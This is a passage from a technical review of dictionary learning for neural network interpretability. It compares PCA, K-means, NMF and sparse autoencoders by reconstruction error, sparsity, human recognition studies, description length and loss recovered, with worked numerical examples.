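The measure also favours K-means, though. All the images come from one class, and the penultimate layer of a classifier tends to place them close together, so the centroids probably point in similar directions. Even unrelated centroids can then have a high cosine similarity. PCA's atoms are perpendicular, so pairing one with the wrong atom from the same set scores zero. In the previous section's example, the two centroids have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the two PCA atoms have a similarity of 0. Part of the large gap in stability may therefore come from the constraints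 again.

**The distance between distributions** compares the whole set of real activations with the whole set of reconstructions, without matching each activation to its own reconstruction. It is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. Fel and colleagues call it FID, which usually means a different distance used to judge generated images.

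The Wasserstein distance between the activations and their reconstructions gives no consistent ranking. NMF is best on EfficientNetV2, PCA is best on ResNet50, and the two tie on MobileNetV2. The Wasserstein distance can't exceed the average distance from an activation to its reconstruction, because moving each activation to its own reconstruction is one way to turn the set of activations into the set of reconstructions. For K-means the two distances are equal, because each activation goes to its nearest centroid and no other assignment could be shorter. The Wasserstein distance can therefore add information beyond reconstruction error only for PCA and NMF.

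**The distance from real activations** measures how far each reconstruction is from the nearest real activation, using a method for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, to check whether it resembles something the network could produce. PCA is worst on all three networks, though the gap is only 0.01 on MobileNetV2. One might expect PCA to do badly, since its reconstructions can contain negative values, which a layer ending in a ReLU never produces. K-means is best on EfficientNetV2 and ties with NMF on the other two networks.

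A dictionary could get a perfect OOD score by reconstructing every image as the same real activation, but the distance between distributions would then be large, so Fel and colleagues treat the two measures as complementary. K-means has a milder version of this problem because it replaces 16,000 activations with about 20 points.

The paper's text and table are sometimes inconsistent about whether higher or lower scores are better. Besides the sparsity mismatch described in the previous section, Fel and colleagues define stability by cosine similarity, where higher is better, but their table marks lower as better. The table's stability values must be distances, because they conclude that K-means and NMF are the most stable. They also write, as a criticism, that K-means has a "low FID" because it collapses the distribution to a few points, although low values are good in the table. Fel's doctoral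 thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reprints the results with the same mismatches.

### The case for NMF as a balance

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is a good compromise between the other two methods and use it for the rest of their paper. Its codes can combine several concepts without using every atom, and its atoms tend to represent parts of objects. The atoms also don't have to be perpendicular, which suits a network that stores features in superposition.

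They recommend applying it to the penultimate layer, because the measures generally improved towards the end of the network when they repeated the comparison on successive blocks of ResNet50.

The scores fit this description. NMF is strictly best in only one of the fifteen comparisons, the distance between distributions on EfficientNetV2, but it is never the only method in last place. However, the constraints guarantee its middle position in error and nearly guarantee it in sparsity. The scores also can't determine how much error is worth accepting for a given number of zeros.

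Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025) weighed the same considerations differently in *Escaping Plato's Cave*. They built an image classifier that represents each class of object as a 3D box covered in feature vectors, and wanted to summarise those vectors as a small set of concepts. They compared K-means, PCA and NMF by classification accuracy, sparsity and a distance between distributions, and chose K-means. They considered a code that assigns each vector to exactly one concept much easier to interpret than a less sparse one.

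A low squared error doesn't guarantee that the classifier makes the same predictions from the reconstructions. *FACE* (2025) reports that on MobileNetV2, reconstructions from CRAFT and ICE, which both use NMF, sometimes changed the predicted class even where their squared error was lower than that of the paper's own method.

### What people could recognise

Fel and colleagues also cite two earlier sets of human experiments to support their choice of NMF. These experiments are more direct evidence because they test whether the atoms mean anything to people. Only the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who developed ICE, compares the three methods within the same procedure.

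The researchers recruited 157 participants online and assigned each at random to one of nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three classifiers. Two of the classifiers, ResNet50 and Inception-V3, were trained on ImageNet. The third was a ResNet50 for recognising bird species. For each of 20 classes, the researchers extracted ten atoms and kept the five that mattered most for the class score.

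Participants saw an image with one region highlighted, next to five rows of example images, one row per atom. They had to choose the row that matched the highlighted region, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. They practised on five images and were tested on fifteen. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%.

| Classifier | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
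| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA clearly on all three classifiers (p < 0.001). Its lead over K-means was statistically significant only on Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), and there was practically no difference on the bird images. K-means beat PCA on both ResNet50 models but not on Inception-V3 (p = 0.75). With only about 17 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

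Zhang and colleagues also measured fidelity, meaning how closely the classifier's outputs from the reconstructions matched its original outputs, for dictionaries of 5 to 50 atoms. PCA was best, NMF was close behind and K-means was worst, the same order as for reconstruction error. But people found PCA's atoms the hardest to recognise, and K-means did about as well as NMF in the tests with people on two of the three classifiers.

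Participants were mostly unaware of the problem. On the ImageNet ResNet50, those who saw PCA atoms were right only 37.8% of the time, but their average confidence was 78.3%, close to the 77.7% of those who saw NMF atoms. Participants also rated the explanations almost equally understandable and satisfying across methods. Asking people whether an explanation makes sense to them would therefore have missed most of what the matching task showed.

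Participants also described each atom in one or two words. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions were, assuming that people would agree about a clear concept. On the bird classifier, descriptions were significantly less similar for PCA (0.59) than for K-means and NMF (both 0.70), but the differences on the two ImageNet classifiers were not significant.

The task may be somewhat unfair to PCA. The example images were those with the highest coefficients for an atom, so participants never saw the images that gave a PCA atom large negative coefficients. If an atom separated dog faces from grass, for example, the participants would have seen only one of the two. PCA's disadvantage here is partly a real weakness, since anyone who wants to understand such an atom has to keep both kinds of image in mind.

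### What helped people predict the classifier

In the CRAFT experiments, Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations help people predict what a classifier will do. They used a test that Colin, Fel and colleagues had run with 1,150 participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) to evaluate heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a prediction.

In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation. They then predicted the classifier's output on seven new images without an explanation. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

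The three scenarios were a husky-or-wolf classifier with a bias to discover, a classifier of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and a red-fox-or-kit-fox classifier whose mistakes were hard to understand. About 80 people took part in each scenario, divided between CRAFT, a version of CRAFT without heatmaps, and ACE, which uses K-means. (For the huskies, Fel and colleagues give a total of 84 participants, but their group sizes add up to 76.)

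| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

With the huskies, participants who used CRAFT predicted 95.5% of the outputs correctly by the last session, compared with 62.9% without explanations. With the leaves, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heatmaps. With the foxes, participants did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

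The fairest comparison with ACE is CRAFT without heatmaps, which scored higher in all three scenarios. This doesn't show that NMF is better than K-means, because the two methods differ in other ways, any of which could have caused the gap. ACE cuts images into segments and fills in the area around them with a uniform value, whereas CRAFT uses rectangular crops. They also rank concepts by importance differently.

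A separate experiment tested whether each NMF atom stands for one coherent thing. Fel and colleagues showed 73 volunteers sets of five crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class, and asked them to find the intruder. People with machine-learning experience found it 70% of the time and others 61%, compared with 20% by chance. Splitting concepts into sub-concepts, by applying NMF again at an earlier layer, raised these figures to 75% and 67%, although only the second increase was statistically significant (p = 0.043). Many of the atoms are therefore recognisable, but the experiment did not test PCA or K-means for comparison.

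The human evidence therefore supports NMF over PCA fairly strongly, but over K-means only weakly. It doesn't establish that sparsity is the reason. PCA's codes are dense, but its atoms also have to be perpendicular and its coefficients can be negative, and Zhang and colleagues blame PCA's weaker results on directions that point to negative values. Separating these explanations would require changing a dictionary's sparsity while keeping the rest of the method fixed, which SAEs allow but PCA and K-means don't.

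## How the two criteria trade off

Researchers can train an SAE at any sparsity level, so one design yields dictionaries ranging from very sparse ones with high error to denser ones with low error. Plotting error against L0 for these dictionaries gives a trade-off curve, and most papers that propose a new SAE support it by showing that its curve is lower than those of other designs.

### Why more active atoms mean less error

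Fix a dictionary and let $e_k(x)$ be the lowest squared error that any code with at most $k$ active atoms can reach on an activation $x$:

$$e_k(x) = \min_{\lVert f \rVert_0 \le k} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i \, d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

Allowing one more active atom can never raise the minimum error. Every code with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients also has at most $k+1$, so the minimum for $k+1$ is taken over all the same codes and some additional ones. Therefore $e_{k+1}(x) \le e_k(x)$.

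In the four-activation example, the two-component PCA dictionary has a total squared error of 26 with no active atoms, 5.2 with one per activation, and 0 with two. The true dictionary also has an error of 26 with no active atoms, but needs only one per activation to reduce it to 0.

The argument also works when the dictionary can change, as long as its width stays the same. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) applies it to the best SAE of a given kind, and gives a simple case in which error rises by exactly as much as L0 falls. Suppose the features are perpendicular directions of length 1, each either present or absent, and every atom matches one feature. Leaving out the atom for a feature that occurs in 10% of inputs lowers L0 by 0.1 and raises the mean squared error by 0.1, so error and L0 always add up to the average number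 of features present.

All of this assumes the best possible codes, which a trained encoder may not find. There are about $10^{146}$ ways to choose 50 atoms out of 16,384, and the encoder has to pick one of them with a single matrix multiplication and a threshold. Gao and colleagues measured part of the error that the encoder adds. They kept the dictionary and each activation's set of active atoms fixed and recomputed only the sizes of the coefficients, which noticeably lowered the error. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, notes that iterative sparse-coding algorithms can close the gap between the encoder's codes and the ideal ones.

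A trained dictionary can therefore do worse than the best possible dictionary of its size. A dictionary of 65,000 atoms could always match one of 16,000 by copying it and leaving the other atoms unused. But when He and colleagues trained both sizes on Qwen3-1.7B, the larger one explained unusually little variance at one early attention layer at both sparsity levels they tried. They suspect that the extra atoms mainly made training harder there.

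### The ℓ1 penalty and shrinkage

The basic SAE minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

where the number $\lambda$ sets the balance. A larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes and a higher error. Nobody can tell in advance which L0 a given $\lambda$ will produce, so researchers train several SAEs and keep the one closest to their target.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) shows how awkward choosing $\lambda$ can be. In one robot-control model, the same $\lambda$ gave very different sparsity at different layers, so each layer needed its own search. In another model, all activations shared an offset that made up 88 to 95% of their length, and no value of $\lambda$ came near the target of 50 active atoms until that offset was removed.

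The penalty also shrinks coefficients that ought to be large, and a simple case gives the exact amount. Take a single atom of length 1 that points in exactly the right direction, and an activation that contains it with strength $a$. The SAE chooses the coefficient $z \ge 0$ that minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

Setting the derivative $-2(a - z) + \lambda$ to zero gives

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

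or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. The coefficient is too small by $\lambda/2$ whatever the strength of the feature, which leaves a squared error of $\lambda^2/4$ even though the atom is right. This is called shrinkage.

In the four-activation example, the true dictionary with $\lambda = 0.4$ gives coefficients of 1.8 and 2.8 instead of 2 and 3, and a total squared error of 0.16. With $\lambda = 2$, the coefficients drop to 1 and 2 and the error rises to 4, which is 15% of the activations' total squared length. L0 is 1 in both cases, so the stronger penalty increases the error without making the codes any sparser.

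*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) measures shrinkage by the factor $\gamma$ that minimizes error when every reconstruction is divided by it. An SAE without shrinkage has $\gamma = 1$. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.92 for $\lambda = 0.4$ and 0.63 for $\lambda = 2$.

### Designs that avoid shrinkage

One remedy is to decide separately which atoms are active and how large their coefficients are. Gated SAEs do this with two paths through the encoder. The penalty acts on the path that selects the atoms, so it no longer shrinks the coefficients. But as Shi and colleagues point out, the penalty still controls sparsity only indirectly.

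TopK SAEs keep only the $k$ largest coefficients of each code. They drop the penalty, and training minimises the squared error alone. This removes the cause of shrinkage and lets the researcher set L0 directly. But every input gets the same number of atoms regardless of its complexity, which Gao and colleagues themselves considered probably suboptimal.

BatchTopK SAEs relax this by applying the limit to a whole batch of inputs. With an average of $k$ atoms per input and a batch of $m$ inputs, they keep the $mk$ largest coefficients in the batch, wherever they occur. Suppose $k$ is 2 and two inputs have the possible coefficients (5, 4, 3) and (2, 0.5, 0.1) on perpendicular atoms. TopK drops the 3 and the 0.1, for a total squared error of 9.01. BatchTopK drops the 0.5 and the 0.1, for a total of 0.26. Both have an average L0 of 2. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within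 the batch, so an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

A JumpReLU SAE leaves a coefficient unchanged if it is above its atom's threshold and sets it to zero if it is below. It penalises the number of active atoms instead of their sizes. For the single atom above, the SAE now minimises $(a - z)^2$, plus $\lambda$ if $z$ is not zero. The lowest possible loss is $\lambda$ if the atom is active and $a^2$ if it is not, so the best choice is to keep the feature at its full size, $z = a$, if $a > \sqrt{\lambda}$, and still to drop weaker features by setting $z = 0$.

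L0 is a count, so it has no useful gradient. Training therefore treats the step at the threshold as a steep slope over a narrow band, which gives an approximate gradient for coefficients inside the band. He and colleagues combine this with a target for L0, so they too can choose the sparsity level beforehand.

Gao and colleagues' refinement experiment helps show how much of the progress comes from removing shrinkage. Recomputing the coefficients tended to increase them in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two designs. Since it left the dictionary and the choice of active atoms unchanged, the rest of TopK's advantage must come from better atoms, a better choice among them, or both.

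### How to read a trade-off curve

Each point on the curve is one trained dictionary, usually plotted with L0 on the horizontal axis and error or explained variance on the vertical axis. By these criteria, a dictionary is better than another if it has lower error at the same L0, or the same error at a lower L0. If it has lower error but a higher L0, the two points alone don't show which design is better, because the other dictionary's design might have had even lower error if trained at the higher L0.

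A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their TopK SAEs on GPT-4 gives an idea of the slope. For width $n$ and $k$ active atoms, it predicts a fraction of variance unexplained of

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k},$$

with $\alpha = -0.50$, $\beta_k = 0.26$, $\beta_n = -0.017$, $\gamma = -0.042$, $\zeta = -1.32$ and $\eta = -0.085$ (this $\gamma$ has nothing to do with shrinkage). Some values, calculated from these coefficients:

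| Width | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active | 256 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 65,536 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Each row is a trade-off curve. Each doubling of the number of active atoms lowers the error by about 0.04. A new design with an error of 0.42 at width 16,384 would be better than existing designs if it used 64 active atoms and worse if it used 256.

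The two rows also show why dictionaries must have the same width to be compared. With 64 active atoms, quadrupling the width lowers the error from 0.47 to 0.40 even though the method is the same. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair because a wider dictionary puts a looser limit on the information in the code.

The training data matter about as much as the architecture. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical text and compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs trained on general text for the same language models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every L0. Both collections use JumpReLU, so the architecture doesn't account for the difference. The same number of atoms can explain more of the variance when the activations come from one subject.

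Reconstruction error also varies by layer. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that it was lowest in the early layers, rose towards the end of the network and then dropped at the final layer. Later tokens in a text are harder to reconstruct than earlier ones, perhaps because more features are present by then. Two curves being compared also need the same normalisation.

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before its error stops falling grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where $n$ is the SAE's width, so doubling the width calls for about 57% more tokens. Two SAEs of different widths trained on the same number of tokens may therefore differ partly because the wider one was stopped too early.

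The trade-off curve becomes uninformative when L0 approaches the number of activation dimensions, because even a PCA-like dictionary with dense codes then reconstructs well. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, such solutions began to appear at around 256 active atoms and were clear at 512. *SAEBench* recommends training each new design at several L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. These findings don't establish whether there is a single correct L0 or what it would be.

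### What published curves show

Gao and colleagues' results are the standard reference for how the curve changes with scale, although the models are now old. At a width of 32,768, the curve for their TopK SAEs was clearly better than the one for ReLU SAEs and about as good as the one for Gated SAEs. The advantage over ReLU grew with width. In the fitted formula, $\gamma$ is negative, so the error falls faster with width when more atoms are active. The part of the error that depends on width falls as $n^{-0.16}$ with 32 active atoms and as $n^{-0.25}$ with 256. The formula's second term doesn't contain $n$, so some error would remain at any width. Larger language models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error with the same number of active atoms.

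In the *Archetypal SAE* paper, Fel and colleagues compared three kinds of SAE (ℓ1, TopK and JumpReLU) with older methods on four large vision models (ConvNeXt, DINO, SigLIP and ViT). They left out PCA and K-means, whose design fixes their sparsity, and replaced ordinary NMF with two relatives that accept negative activations. Semi-NMF requires only the codes to be non-negative, and Convex-NMF builds each atom as a weighted average of activations.

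The SAEs had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity on these models. This is a real advantage, but also the most likely one to appear, because SAEs are trained for both low error and sparsity. The basic forms of Semi-NMF and Convex-NMF, like ordinary NMF, have no sparsity penalty.

In 2026, He and colleagues plotted two measures of quality for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over all layers, at target L0 values of 80 and 160. Explained variance hardly changed with L0, but replacing activations with their reconstructions generally harmed the language model's predictions less when L0 was higher. So whether doubling the number of active atoms seems worthwhile depends on which measure is used.

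These curves have only two sparsity levels per width, so they can't show whether explained variance would drop at an L0 of 20 or 40. The flatness might also come from a few directions with very large variance, which can keep explained variance high at any L0.

### A dictionary that memorises its data

Neither reconstruction error nor L0 penalizes the width of a dictionary. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one atom for each activation in the data, so every code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the error is zero.

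On the four activations of the running example, the memorising dictionary ties with the true one. The true dictionary also has zero error and one active atom per input, because each activation happens to contain a single feature. Adding a fifth activation that contains both features, (2, 0) + (1.2, 1.6) = (3.2, 1.6), breaks the tie. The true dictionary needs two atoms for it, so its L0 rises to 1.2. The memorising dictionary gets a fifth atom and keeps its L0 of 1. It now has the same error as the true dictionary and better sparsity, although it contains no information beyond the data.

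The ℓ1 penalty doesn't help. With atoms of length 1, the true dictionary encodes the new activation, (3.2, 1.6), with coefficients 2 and 2, for an ℓ1 norm of 4. An atom pointing at the activation needs a coefficient of only 3.58, the activation's length. No exact encoding with atoms of length 1 can have a smaller ℓ1 norm than that. Dorrell uses this argument to show that, given enough width, one atom per activation is an optimal solution to the ℓ1 problem. Fewer atoms are enough if several activations lie on the same ray from the offset, as (2, 0) and (3, 0) do, or lie so close to the offset that encoding them would raise the penalty more than it would lower the reconstruction error.

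Gao and colleagues and *SAEBench* both describe the limit of this process, an infinitely wide dictionary that reconstructs every input perfectly with one active atom but explains nothing.

No one would train such a dictionary, and testing it on new activations would reveal the problem, because memorised atoms fit new data badly. But that test would not reveal a milder version of the problem. If two features often occur together, a dictionary with an atom for the combination can use one active atom instead of two each time they do, on new data as much as on old. Mencattini and colleagues show that under tight limits on width and L0, the SAE with the lowest error will merge features in this way when they occur together often enough. Whether it merges them depends on how often they occur together, not on how strongly they are correlated.

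### Putting both criteria on one scale

Description length can be used to penalize width. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit activations to a receiver who already has the dictionary. For each activation, the sender must name the active atoms, give their coefficients and correct the remaining error. By this criterion, the best dictionary is the one with the shortest description length.

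Specifying which $k$ of $n$ atoms are active takes $\log_2 \binom{n}{k}$ bits, enough to number every possible choice. For 50 active atoms, this is about 486 bits at width 16,384 and 586 at width 65,536. Quadrupling the width therefore adds 100 bits per activation, or 2 bits per active atom.

Calculating from the fraction of zeros gives almost the same figure. *BitSparse* (2026), on storing activations compactly, gives the number of bits per coefficient as the entropy of the pattern of zeros plus the bits for the non-zero values. At width 16,384 with 50 active atoms, the pattern takes about 490 bits in total.

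If each coefficient takes 7 bits, the total for 50 active atoms is about 836 bits with the narrower dictionary and 936 with the wider one. To bring its total below 836 bits, the wider dictionary has to reach the same error with 44 active atoms instead of 50.

The error can go on the same scale. If the remaining errors are roughly Gaussian and of similar size in all $d$ dimensions, cutting the squared error from $e$ to $e'$ saves

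$$\frac{d}{2} \log_2 \frac{e}{e'}$$

bits when the receiver needs the activations to a fixed, fine precision. For $d = 768$, halving the error saves 384 bits. At width 16,384, going from 50 to 51 active atoms costs about 15 bits, so the extra atom pays for itself if it lowers the squared error by at least 2.7%. This gives an exchange rate between the two criteria, which the trade-off curve doesn't provide.

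Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed description length as a rule for choosing SAEs. They don't count bits for the error. Instead they fix how much error is tolerable, train SAEs of various widths and sparsity levels that stay within it, round the coefficients as coarsely as the tolerance allows, and pick the SAE whose codes take the fewest bits. For a quick estimate they use the upper bound

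$$L_0 \, (B + \log_2 n),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits per coefficient.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 atoms, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per coefficient, the bound gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the activation at the same precision takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE, because its reconstruction leaves out 7% of the variance. By the formula above, explaining 93% of the variance saves about 1,470 bits, hardly more than the code costs. (The bound does pay unnecessarily for the order of the atoms, and without that the code costs about 1,100 bits.)

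Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the memorising extreme, a dictionary with one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. They give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they multiply the two parts of their formula where they should add them. The correct value is about 2,006 bits. The SAE's description length is still shorter, but by a much smaller margin.

Their one experiment trained SAEs on the pixels of handwritten digit images instead of on a network's activations. Among SAEs with the same error, narrow ones with many active atoms learned small fragments or PCA-like patterns, and wide ones with few active atoms learned close to whole digits from the data. The SAE that gave the shortest description of the data was between these extremes, and its atoms looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it is based on inspecting samples of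 atoms from one simple dataset.

They also worked out when it is worth adding an atom for a combination of features. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. The SAE can have two atoms, one for each feature, or three: one for A alone, one for B alone, and one for both together.

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two atoms | L0, three atoms | Bits, two atoms | Bits, three atoms |
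|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

L0 favours the third atom in both cases. Description length favours it only if A and B occur together in at least about 2.5% of inputs, which is 2.5 times the rate expected by chance.

The forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* omits the bits needed to send the dictionary, on the grounds that they are negligible when spread over a large dataset. This is true for ordinary SAEs. A dictionary of 16,384 atoms with 768 numbers each, at 16 bits per number, adds only 0.03 bits per activation over 8 billion activations. But a dictionary that memorises all 8 billion activations would easily win under this rule, because it needs just 33 bits to identify the right atom for each activation and leaves no error to correct. Sending that dictionary takes as many bits as sending the raw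 activations, so the rule needs to either count those bits or measure error on new data.

Description length also penalizes width only mildly at realistic sizes. By Gao and colleagues' formula, a dictionary with 16,384 atoms needs 128 active ones to reach an error of 0.43, whereas one with 65,536 needs about 42. At 7 bits per coefficient, the first code takes about 1,970 bits and the second about 800. The wider dictionary is therefore better by description length, as it is by L0.

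Later work also treats dictionary learning as compression, but most of it does not penalize dictionary width. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the ℓ1 norm as the penalty on a code, and Mencattini and colleagues use L0 with no penalty on the dictionary. A forum post, *Standard SAEs might be incoherent*, recommends description length because one dictionary can offer several codes for the same activations with equal error and equal L0, so another criterion is needed to choose between them. None of the three tests whether choosing SAEs by description length gives more meaningful atoms on a language model.

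The nearest evidence is older and mixed. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention experiments on artificial data by Bricken and co-workers, in which a related measure of information changed direction at the dictionary size that matched the true number of features. But Bricken's group abandoned total information as a guide when working on a real language model.

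## What squared error counts and what it leaves out

A feature's contribution to the squared error depends on how often the feature occurs and how strong it is, not on what it means or how the network uses it.

### Frequency times squared strength

Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all other features. If the dictionary has no atom for it, each input that contains the feature with strength $f$ adds $f^2$ to the squared error. If the feature occurs in a share $p$ of inputs, with a mean squared strength of $s$ when present, leaving it out costs

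$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = p\,s.$$

Leaving out a feature that occurs in 10% of inputs with a mean squared strength of 1 adds 0.1 to the mean squared error. Leaving out a feature that occurs in one input in 100,000 with a mean squared strength of 25 adds 0.00025, which is 400 times less. A dictionary could leave out 400 such rare features and add no more error than by leaving out the single common one, even if one of the 400 is what the reader is looking for.

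A sparsity penalty doesn't change this much. If each active atom adds $\lambda$ to the training loss, an atom for the feature lowers the total by $p(s - \lambda)$. With unlimited width, adding the atom would lower the loss whenever $s$ exceeds $\lambda$, however rare the feature is. But width is limited, so some features get no atom, and these are usually the rarer ones.

O'Neill and colleagues give this competition as a reason to train dictionaries on a single subject, since those trained on general text mostly capture frequent, generic patterns. They cite Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which can list all the London boroughs when asked, although a dictionary of 34 million atoms had atoms for only about 60% of them. In tests on artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also found a bias towards frequent features.

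A feature's strength can distort the error even more than its frequency, because the error depends on the square of the strength. The massive activations described in the second section are the extreme case. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstructions afterwards. With the same number of active atoms, the error outside that direction fell by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8–4.9% for the other models they tested. The reconstructions also harmed the language model's predictions up to 44% less.

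A feature that is always present can cost nothing at all. If the dictionary has an offset, the offset can include the missing feature's average contribution, and the cost drops from $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ to the variance of $f$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] - \mathbb{E}[f]^2$$

When data are centred, omitting a feature that is present in every input with the same strength adds no squared error. PCA on centred data can therefore miss the dog's head in a collection where every picture shows one, as Fel and colleagues warned. Capturing such a feature doesn't raise explained variance either. Adding pictures without dogs would make the feature vary, so the error from omitting a concept depends on the collection as much as on the network.

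### Rebuilding an activation and explaining an output

Fel and colleagues first extract a dictionary of concepts that rebuilds the activations, then separately score each atom's importance by its influence on the classifier's output. An atom's importance score can differ greatly from its contribution to the reconstruction. For instance, an atom for grass may help rebuild the activation for a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn but have little influence on whether the network recognises the breed.

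An atom's contribution to squared error can differ greatly from its effect on a classifier's output. At the penultimate layer, a class score is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, $w \cdot x$, plus a constant, so an atom $d$ with coefficient $f$ adds $f\,(w \cdot d)$ to the score. Suppose two perpendicular unit-length atoms represent grass and a facial marking. The grass atom has a coefficient of 3 and is perpendicular to $w$, while the marking atom has a coefficient of 0.5 and $w \cdot d = 10$. Leaving out the grass atom adds 9 to the squared error without changing the score, whereas leaving out the marking atom adds only 0.25 but lowers the score by 5.

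A language model's output depends nonlinearly on its intermediate activations, so researchers have to intervene on an activation to find out which parts of it affect the output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction that reflects how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce that token, now or later. They also computed vectors for many concepts, each from the model's activation after a request to talk about that concept. They then split each concept vector into two parts, a sum of 16 token directions and a remainder. The first part typically carried only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

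The researchers next asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped one of the two parts of the chosen item's representation for another item's, scaling the changes to the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped the small part, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A reconstruction that kept just the remainder would have a low squared error but would lack most of what the model uses to name the concept.

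The comparison somewhat favours the small part, because the researchers chose the token directions for their effect on output. The remainder has some use too, because the model could still write fluently and parse text when the researchers suppressed those directions. Shi and colleagues point out that the report did not test whether SAE reconstructions lose the small part.

### Loss recovered

A more direct test of a dictionary is to run a language model on some text, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The increase in next-token loss measures how much worse the model's predictions become. This loss is the average negative log probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next.

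Papers often convert this into a percentage called loss recovered. Let $L_{\text{orig}}$ be the original loss, $L_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with reconstructions, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss when every activation at that layer is zero. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rec}} - L_{\text{orig}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

If the loss is 2.5 for the original model, 3.0 with the dictionary's reconstruction and 12.5 for the baseline, the dictionary recovers 1 − 0.5/10 = 95% of the loss. But a rise of 0.5 in the loss means the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by 39%. The 95% figure is high because the baseline is so bad. A loss of 12.5 is about what a model would get by giving every token in a vocabulary of 256,000 the same probability.

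Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to express the language-modeling loss as the amount of compute needed to train a model to that loss. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million atoms, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The score also depends on the baseline. Some researchers replace activations with their mean instead of zero, which usually raises the loss less. If the loss with mean activations were 7.5, the same dictionary would recover only 90%. Shi and colleagues note that scores with different baselines are not comparable. Comparing scores across layers can also mislead. If zeroing one attention layer raises the loss only from 2.5 to 2.6, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.55 recovers just 50%, although it raises the loss only a tenth as much as the reconstruction in the first example.

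Next-token loss also does not measure changes in how probability is divided among the tokens that don't come next. Suppose the original model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to three tokens, and the reconstruction changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token comes next, the loss is the same, although the model now ranks the other two in the opposite order. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares all the probabilities, is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.42 here.

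### When activation error and model loss disagree

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the network's output. They inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 small, ran the remaining layers, and minimised an ℓ1 penalty on the code plus the KL divergence from the original predictions. This loss did not reward matching the activation itself. A second version also had to match the activations at later layers, to discourage it from producing the right output through different computations in those layers. The baseline was ordinary SAEs trained on squared error at one layer.

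For closer study, Braun and colleagues picked one SAE of each kind with a similar rise in next-token loss:

| Training | L0 | Atoms in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at one layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

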